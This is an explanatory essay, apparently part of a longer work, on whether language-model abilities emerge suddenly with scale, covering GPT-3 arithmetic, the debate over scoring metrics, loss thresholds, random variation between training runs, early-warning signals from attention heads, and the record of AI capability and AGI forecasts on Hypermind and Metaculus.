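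If hacking skill needs targeted training, a company can avoid it by leaving that training out. If it comes with general programming ability, the company would have to remove it on purpose, which might make the model worse at programming. Within weeks, Anthropic experimented with reducing the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. That model is less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so comparing the two can't show how well the attempt worked.

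## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Developers can prepare for an unplanned ability if smaller models show a weak version of it first. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear without this warning, though researchers disagree about whether such sudden jumps are real.

### GPT-3's arithmetic at eight sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes and tested each model on ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. Each prompt contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table shows the results for three kinds of problem.

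| Weights | Adding two-digit numbers | Adding three-digit numbers | Multiplying two-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 1.35% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 2.9% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 2.85% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 4.25% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 7.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 29.2% |

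Memorisation can explain very little of GPT-3's success at three-digit addition. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as not carrying a 1, which suggests that it was calculating its answers.

The big jump in three-digit addition comes between the two largest GPT-3 models, which have 13 billion and 175 billion weights. The larger is 13 times the size of the smaller, while each earlier increase in size was only 1.7 to 2.8 times. OpenAI published no GPT-3 model between these two sizes, so the scores can't show how steep the rise was. A model with 50 billion weights might have got 40 percent right, and the rise would then look much more gradual.

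The same models improved quite differently on word puzzles, although OpenAI scored those just as strictly. In one puzzle, some letters are moved from the end of a word to the front, so that "inevitably" becomes "lyinevitab", and the model has to recover the original. Scores rose fairly steadily, from 5 percent for the smallest model to 38 percent for the largest. In another, the model has to recover a word spelled backwards, and every model got less than 1 percent right.

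### What Wei and colleagues counted as a jump

To find more cases like three-digit addition, Wei and colleagues went through published results for several families of language models, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They mostly compared models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with the size of the network and the amount of text. They treated an ability as absent from models that did no better than chance and present in models that scored well above it.

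Many of the tests came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. The survey's examples from BIG-Bench include unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. The table gives some of the thresholds Wei and colleagues list.

| Ability | Family | Smallest model that showed it | Training operations |
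|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million weights | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written steps in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
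| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

An ability can pass this test long before it is useful. The threshold for three-digit arithmetic is 13 billion weights, but GPT-3 at that size got only 8 percent of the additions right. The thresholds also vary widely, since a model with 40 million weights is tiny even by the standards of 2020.

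The Word in Context test shows why such thresholds made people cautious about predicting what larger models can't do. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI suggested that the problem might be GPT-3's design or training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM, which used the same general design as GPT-3, did better than guessing.

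The model families also differed in ways other than size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text or design details may explain this. A developer therefore can't use the table to predict when a differently trained model will acquire the same ability.

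### How scoring can produce a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued instead in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. They write that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while other metrics show smooth and predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

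Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same independent chance, $p$, of getting each token right. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$, which is about 3 percent when $p$ is 0.7, 35 percent when it is 0.9, and 90 percent when it is 0.99. Even at 0.7 the model gets most tokens right, but a test that counts only perfect answers hardly shows it.

The same calculation connects these scores to the loss. For an answer of $L$ tokens, with a loss of $\ell = -\ln p$ on each,

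$$\text{chance of a perfect answer} = p^L = e^{-L\ell}$$

Suppose the loss on the answer tokens halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The loss then improves regularly, but the last column of the table below stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs quickly.

| Size compared with the smallest model | Loss per token | Average number of tokens right, out of ten | Perfect answers |
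|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |

Longer answers make the effect stronger, as with the programs that GPT-3 and Codex had to write.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, even though the answer is a single letter. They usually give a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10 percent to the correct option and 40 percent to a wrong one. A larger model assigns them 28 and 30 percent, and a still larger one assigns them 31 and 29. Most of the improvement comes between the first and second models, but only the third gets the point.

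### Too few test questions

A short test can also make a weak ability look absent. If a model's true success rate is $q$, the chance that it gets all of $n$ questions wrong is $(1-q)^n$. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. With 2,000 questions, that chance falls to about 14 percent.

The four smallest GPT-3 models got between 3 and 11 of their 2,000 three-digit additions right. If OpenAI had used only 100 problems, each of these models would more likely than not have scored zero. A graph would then have shown no sign of the ability, although the models had it in a very weak form.

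### Removing jumps and creating them

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers in two ways. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they counted how many tokens in each answer needed correcting, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems, and on these even the small models did measurably better than chance.

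Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent of these appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities it had given to the options, the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues' last experiments used small image networks, for which nobody had reported sudden abilities. One kind of network compresses a photograph and reconstructs it, and larger versions make steadily smaller errors. When the researchers replaced the average error with the share of photographs whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, a sharp jump appeared. They got a similar effect with networks that identify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network identified every character in a group. These experiments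 prove that a score can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they can't prove that every jump in a language model has the same cause.

OpenAI's published scores allow a rough check of the explanation for three-digit addition. If every answer had four digits and a model had the same independent chance of getting each digit right, that chance would have to be 20, 26, 23, 27, 29, 31, 54 and 95 percent, from the smallest model to the largest, to produce the scores in the first table. From the sixth model to the eighth, the rise from 1 to 80 percent for whole answers becomes a much gentler rise from 31 to 95 percent for single digits. But the seventh model still improves on the sixth by more than the sixth improves on the first. These figures are only illustrative, because some answers have three digits, GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits, and one forgotten carry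 can affect more than one digit.

Strict scoring doesn't always produce a jump, either. GPT-3's scores on the shifted-letter puzzle and Codex's on HumanEval rose smoothly, although neither test gives credit for a partly correct answer. Whether a jump appears also depends on how difficult the task is for the models tested. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, note that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

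### Why a strict score may still be the right one

People who use a model often need the whole answer to be right. If an invoice comes to 4,871 dollars and a model writes 4,771, three of the four digits are right, but the customer pays the wrong amount. A program with one wrong token may not run. For these users, a model that goes from 3 to 90 percent perfect answers has become useful, even if its probabilities changed smoothly.

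*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* makes the related point that choosing a score partly means deciding what counts as mastering a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves suddenly under one score but smoothly under another. By Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether someone could have extrapolated the ability from smaller models. A score that rises smoothly makes extrapolation easier, but only if someone has thought to measure it and knows how it relates to the result users care about.

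Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year before Schaeffer and colleagues published theirs. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose test scores were flat. They therefore accepted that a score can hide progress. But they called this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where no long answer has to be perfect. They added that the loss did not let them predict the model size at which test scores would rise.

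The example of the three multiple-choice models weakens the point about classification, because a test with one-letter answers can also hide progress. A stronger reply would need to show that the probability the models assign to the correct answer stays flat and then starts to rise.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found such a pattern on two tests. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size.

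Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A small model trained on a lot of text performed like a larger one trained on less. This helps explain why size alone is a poor guide to when an ability will appear. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA models. The version with 13 billion weights beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

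On eight of the 12 tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. A loss of 2.2 means that a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 percent.

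For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also used scores that give credit for partial progress. One was the probability of the correct option. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $C$ the number of options. The model gives option $j$ of question $i$ the probability $\hat{y}_{ij}$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

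Both scores showed the same threshold. The Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold, but the models weren't necessarily learning the answers. With four options, a model that gives a wrong answer 100 percent probability gets a Brier score of 2. If it later gives each option 25 percent, its score improves to 0.75, although it still can't tell which answer is right.

This is good evidence that MMLU's scoring method does not fully explain the flat stretch in its scores. Familiarity with the question format doesn't seem to explain it either, because a reading test called RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires knowledge of subjects such as law and history, while RACE supplies a text that contains the answer.

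The researchers checked the smoother scores only on the two exam tests, so strict scoring may still explain the threshold on the word problems. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies to their mixture of text and their list of tokens, and a developer with other data would have to find the threshold again. Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below the threshold, so a developer who tested the model often during training would see the ability while it was still weak, but could not have predicted it from earlier test scores.

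Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. An ability then no longer counts as emergent in one model family merely because its developers trained the models on too little text. The definition keeps the central claim that nobody can predict every ability by extrapolating from weaker models.

### Differences between training runs

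Two networks of the same size can turn out differently even if they train on the same text, because their starting weights are random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how much this affects when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many points in training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts at each size.

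One of their tasks was to continue a repeated sequence. The prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and the model had to write the next 9. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. On average, the larger models learned it earlier.

Within a single training run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, these copies are 1,000 steps apart. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because probability reflects partial progress.

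The researchers traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each token draws on each earlier one. Before the jump, the important heads drew on all earlier tokens about equally. Afterwards, some drew on the token before the current one and others on the place in the sequence that the model had to copy. When the researchers transferred the new patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model from before the jump, it gained most of the ability, which shows that the lack of these patterns had limited it.

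They also trained small transformers on artificial puzzles whose correct attention pattern they knew. In one puzzle, each output depended on 3 of 16 binary digits, and the network had to find out which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the network found the digits for another output. When the researchers built the correct pattern into the network, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

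These results suggest how individual models can change suddenly while the average changes smoothly. If 2 in 10 small models, 5 in 10 medium ones and 9 in 10 large ones learn a task, a developer who trains one model of each size might see failure, failure and success, and call the ability emergent. With ten models of each size, the developer would see the success rate rise from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. Baherwani and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that found a similar pattern on many tasks, where models of the same size tended either to solve a task reliably or to fail completely.

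OpenAI published only one GPT-3 model at each size, so its scores can't show how much luck contributed to the jump in arithmetic. The Pythia study can't settle this either, because its largest model is less than one four-hundredth the size of GPT-3 and its tasks are simple, like copying and completing patterns. A model with hundreds of billions of weights probably learns such basic skills very early in every run. No one knows whether harder skills, such as finding software flaws, depend on luck in the same way.

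Hong and Hong also report a sudden change in a network with 3.6 million weights, which they trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At one point in training, the statistics of its words shifted without any visible change in the loss. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single tiny network that was only learning to spell.

### Advance warning in small models

If an ability depends on attention patterns that form in a certain order, it might be possible to predict the ability from an early pattern. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) claims to have done this for copying, which depends on attention heads called induction heads. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head finds the first occurrence and copies whatever came after it. A simpler kind of head, which only looks at the previous token, usually forms first.

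Howe trained 45 transformers with at most two layers on an artificial language. Thirty could learn to copy, and did so after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The other 15 could not, because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. Howe used these 15 as a check for false alarms.

In the 30 models that learned, the previous-token head passed a fixed level about 975 steps before copying appeared, or roughly 15 percent of the run. The models in which the head formed first were almost always the first to copy. Training loss ranked the models equally well, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was practically under way. None of the 15 models that did not learn triggered a warning.

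Howe then finalized the rule, published it and tested it on new models. For each model, the rule gave a 300-step range in which copying should appear. Copying appeared within that range in all ten models with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

Howe also looked for cases where the rule would fail. In a language where the previous token is useful for other reasons, the early head formed even in ten models that could never learn to copy, and the rule gave a false alarm for all of them. Adding a second condition, based on the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the number of examples per step changed how many steps ahead the warning came, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion. Copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step count at the warning.

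The early head also formed first in public models from Pythia and from OLMo, a family made by the Allen Institute for AI. This supports the order of events in ordinary language models, but not the precise forecasts. Howe had only one run for each Pythia set-up, and all of the runs began to show copying at the same saved version. The ten random starts that Baherwani and colleagues used could provide a further test, though a coarse one, because copying appeared in Howe's Pythia models at around step 1,000 and the previous saved version is from step 512.

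Howe designed the language, the rule and the trials that the rule passed, so tests by other researchers would be valuable. To use the method, someone must also know which ability to watch for and which part of the network forms before it. Researchers had studied copying in small transformers for years before Howe's work, but OpenAI had not anticipated abilities like DALL·E's redrawing.

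## What surprising abilities mean for forecasts

Forecasts about AI models go wrong in three ways. Forecasters misjudge how fast scores on a known test will rise, overlook an ability, or underrate an existing model because nobody has found a good way to use it. These mistakes need different remedies, and some are better reasons than others to expect general AI sooner.

### Misjudging a known score

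In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, the group's own set of problems from mathematics contests. Another was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The third tested systems on videos, and the fourth on pictures altered to fool them. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are.

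Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Altered pictures (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best system in 2021 solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt thought at the time that even this was surprisingly fast. Google passed 50 percent three years early with a model called Minerva, which it presented on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast for 2022 would have looked far better.

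Each forecaster had also given a range of likely scores, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell far out in the tails, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety had put the chance of a MATH score above 50.3 percent by 2026 at only about one in four.

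One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested checking how scores on earlier tests had changed soon after release, which would have helped. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication. A very low score on a new test can be a poor guide to the next year's scores because few people have tried the test yet.

The forecasts improved after this failure. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, which he later checked in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score had reached 69.6 percent, while the Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had expected about 21 percent. That score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle of his range. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can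 post predictions, was about as accurate.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time but were again much too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had publicly noted that combining two existing systems would already give about 74. He also judged that in a separate 2022 tournament, which asked about 2024, AI experts were doing better than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. The ranking comes from one of the competitors and is based on two tests, but it does suggest that people who follow a field closely can correct a large error within a year, at least for a test they already know.

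### Leaving an ability off the list

Developers can't forecast a model's score on a test that no one has thought of. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a general problem with large models. Developers can predict a model's loss quite precisely from its size, its training text and the computing power used, but they can't predict its particular abilities in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Each task is a tiny part of everything a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

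Their examples of quick change include GPT-3's three-digit addition, so the objection that strict scoring creates jumps applies to them too. But their argument about unlisted abilities doesn't depend on jumps, because a language model accepts any text as input, and an ability can stay unknown until someone types the input that reveals it.

To demonstrate this, the researchers at Anthropic asked models to predict whether a person who had been arrested would commit another crime within two years, a task for which they think nobody should use a language model. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had already scored for the same purpose. Each prompt gave some worked examples, then described a defendant in a few sentences.

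The models' accuracy rose with size, and the largest, with 52 billion weights, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS. The largest model was also biased in much the same way as COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted a new crime 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the language model, the ratio was 2.21 when the prompt mentioned race and 1.5 when it did not.

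Nobody had trained the models to do this, and without the experiment nobody would have known that they could. The ability improved with size, so someone who had tested the smaller models could have made a reasonable guess about the largest one. But as with GPT-3's web pages and DALL·E's sketches, forecasters lacked a reason to run the test, and better extrapolation methods would not have given them one.

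Limiting a product to one purpose doesn't solve the problem either. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for role-playing. Players found that the right input would get it to talk about anything, which gave them access to most of GPT-3's abilities.

Ganguli and colleagues also explain why companies keep building models whose abilities they can't list in advance. Companies can predict a model's loss, and a lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, so the investment is fairly safe. They can therefore be confident that the next model will be more useful in general without knowing how people will use or misuse it.

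### Underrating a finished model

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that large language models could solve many more mathematical problems than they did with ordinary prompts. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. When the researchers added the steps to the solved example in the prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the problem right.

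Eight such examples were enough for most of the tests, and the models' weights stayed the same. The largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent.

Each step that a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, which could explain the improvement, but so could the extra computation that goes with a longer answer. To test whether extra computation was enough, the researchers had the models write a row of dots before answering, and the scores stayed about the same as without any steps. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. The improvement seems to have depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and the method helped only at around 100 billion weights.

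A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it for the final answer. The table shows results for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Task | Asked for the answer directly | "Let's think step by step" |
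|---|---|---|
| Word problems with several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three objects that people swap | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| Common-sense questions | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The sentence did not help with common-sense questions, which usually need knowledge more than a series of steps. Some of the other gains partly reflect a poor starting prompt. On a task about flipped coins, direct prompting scored 12.8 percent with one wording of the request for the final answer and 53.8 percent with another, while step-by-step prompting scored about 90 percent. The gain on MultiArith is more solid, because direct prompting scored 17.7 and 22.7 percent with the two wordings and step-by-step prompting scored about 79 percent with both.

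A forecaster who had relied on this model's published MultiArith scores would have underrated it by some 60 points, and no new model was needed to show the mistake. To compare such gains with the effect of building larger models, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express them in units of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a technique. If a model without the technique would need compute $C'$ to reach that score, then

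$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

On GSM8K, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights and step-by-step prompting did better than one with 540 billion weights and ordinary prompting. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 9 times as much compute (540/62). Step-by-step prompting therefore improved the smaller model's score by at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. If developers tripled the compute of their models each year, that increase would take about two years.

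Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance on some test as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and several as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, though some techniques needed up to 100 times as much compute to produce each answer. The gains also depended heavily on the task. Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on factual and mathematical questions than a model trained with 20 times as much compute. It also had a translation tool but got no better at translating.

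These are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments and could often give only a lower bound. They have little confidence in any single figure but more in the overall pattern. They also found that step-by-step prompting helped newer models less, perhaps because developers had already begun to train models to write out their reasoning.

Minerva, the model behind the MATH surprise, was also an improved version of a finished model. After publishing PaLM in April 2022, Google trained it further on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text, had it answer each question many times, and took the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues put the combined gain at more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests, for about a tenth of PaLM's original training cost. The forecasters could not have known about PaLM in 2021, but even after its release the record on MATH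 stayed at about 7 percent until Minerva. Much of their error therefore came from what people could do with an existing model, and less of it from how fast models were growing.

Testers still face this problem. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt to attack a simulated company network. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens.

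### Metaculus before and after Gato

Shortly after DeepMind published Gato in May 2022, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was 2035, about a decade earlier than before the announcement, according to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. People could easily take this to mean that Gato alone had brought general AI ten years closer.

Metaculus has two long-running questions on the subject. The easier one is about when someone will announce a "weakly general" system. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, such a system must be able to do several things at once, including solving the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question is about a "general" system and includes a long conversation test with images and sound.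 The forum post's description fits the harder question.

Forecast dates for AGI had begun to fall before Gato. A forum post titled *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) reported that the date on the easier question had dropped to 2036. The comments on the post date from 12 April, a month before Gato. According to one of them, the date had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. It fell again, to 2033, within about a week. Observers at the time linked the drop to DALL·E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, all released in the preceding weeks. In a later discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter thought the fall had started in December 2021, before any of these models came out, while another found the data too noisy to tell.

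Gato probably accounts for only part of the ten-year change, because forecasters on the harder question had seen the same news in April. Subtracting the April drop from the ten years would not give Gato's share, because the two figures come from different questions.

Gato gave people a specific reason to change their forecasts on the easier question. One forecaster explained on LessWrong that he had doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and video games in a single system, even once it was possible. After Gato combined them, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. This was a sensible response to the wording of the question, but it is little evidence of how soon a machine will be able to do most human work.

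The dates were also unstable because there were few forecasters and Metaculus gives more weight to recent predictions. On a question with about 300 forecasters, fewer than 20 new predictions can noticeably move the combined date. About 60 new people joined the easier question within a few days in April 2022, when blogs were discussing it.

The table shows how both dates have moved since then.

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
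|---|---|---|
| April 2022, before Gato | 2036, then 2033 | |
| May 2022, after Gato | | 2035 |
| September 2022 | | 2043 |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 |
| February to April 2026 | April 2028 | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

By September 2022, the forecast date for general AI was back at 2043, so most of the ten-year shift had reversed within four months. The date had moved earlier again by March 2023, when *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported both forecasts. It has barely changed since then. Metaculus's forecast was July 2033 in June 2025, April 2033 in February 2026 (according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki), and October 2032 in the latest reading, taken from Metaculus's own list of questions on 26 July 2026.

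Forecasts for the easier question, when weakly general AI will arrive, have instead moved later. In early 2023, forecasters expected it in a little over two years, and at one point in January 2026. Both dates have passed. A copy of the question at Longterm Wiki from April 2026 gives April 2028, and by July the date was August 2028. Enthusiasm after a series of surprises can therefore lead to forecasts that are too early.

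Extrapolating the revisions themselves gives even worse results. A commenter in the 2023 discussion fitted a line to the changes in the forecast date since the start of 2022 and found that it was getting 16 years closer each year. At that rate, general AI would have arrived on Halloween 2023.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by testing small models and extrapolating from them. They usually start with the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula:

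$$\mathcal{L}(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of weights and $d$ is the amount of training data. The constant $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. Developers train many small models, find the values of $\epsilon$, $\zeta$, $\eta$, $\iota$ and $\kappa$ that best fit the models' losses, and then put in the size and amount of data of the model they want to build to predict its loss.

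To predict an ability, forecasters also need to know how the loss relates to a test score, and small errors in the predicted loss can become large errors in the predicted score. Suppose a task has answers of 20 tokens, and small models have a loss of 1 per token. One team estimates that the loss falls by 50 percent with every tenfold increase in size, and another estimates 45 percent. For a model 1,000 times larger, the first team predicts a loss of 0.125 per token and the second 0.166. Using the formula for perfect answers from the discussion of scoring, $e^{-20\ell}$, the first team expects 8.2 percent of answers to be perfect, more than twice the second team's 3.6 percent.

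OpenAI used a method of this kind for GPT-4. During training, it used the results of much smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, the programming test it had written for Codex. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the prediction was close to the actual result. OpenAI used the logarithm of the success rate, which makes small improvements visible. On that scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 is as large a gain as going from one in 100 to one in 10. The method requires a known test and small models that succeed at least occasionally, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict an ability it wasn't testing for.

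When small models do no better than guessing, fine-tuning can sometimes reveal an ability that larger ones will have. Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed this in 2024. For example, three small models might all score 25 percent on a test with four options. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the largest reaches 40 percent, and after fine-tuning on 10,000, the middle one does too. More examples thus lower the model size at which the ability appears. The researchers measure how far this size shifts and use that to estimate what it would be without fine-tuning. Someone still has to choose the task and collect the examples, and the method only works for predicting the abilities of models moderately larger than those tested.

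Lourie and colleagues examined why small experiments often mislead people about large models. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked it on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular pattern. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

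Small models are hard to tune because few settings suit them. Only 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings will therefore make small models look worse than they are and get the trend wrong. Trying many settings to forecast the loss better is practical, since the smallest models train in less than an hour on one processor. But Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation still magnifies small errors, and their largest model was tiny by the standards of 2026.

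Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use one model to predict the abilities of another with the same loss. This comparison no longer holds when the data changes, as it did between GPT-3 and Codex.

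Howe, who forecast when small networks would learn to copy, found a similar limit in other experiments, on networks that memorise their training examples long before they learn to solve new ones. A forecasting rule based on several measurements gave about 10,400 training steps of warning, or 60 percent of the delay before the networks learned the general solution. When Howe changed how the networks trained, the rule stopped working. Some simpler measurements were less affected by the change but gave false alarms in other settings. AI companies often change their training methods, so a rule that worked for one generation of models may fail for the next.

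### The recent record

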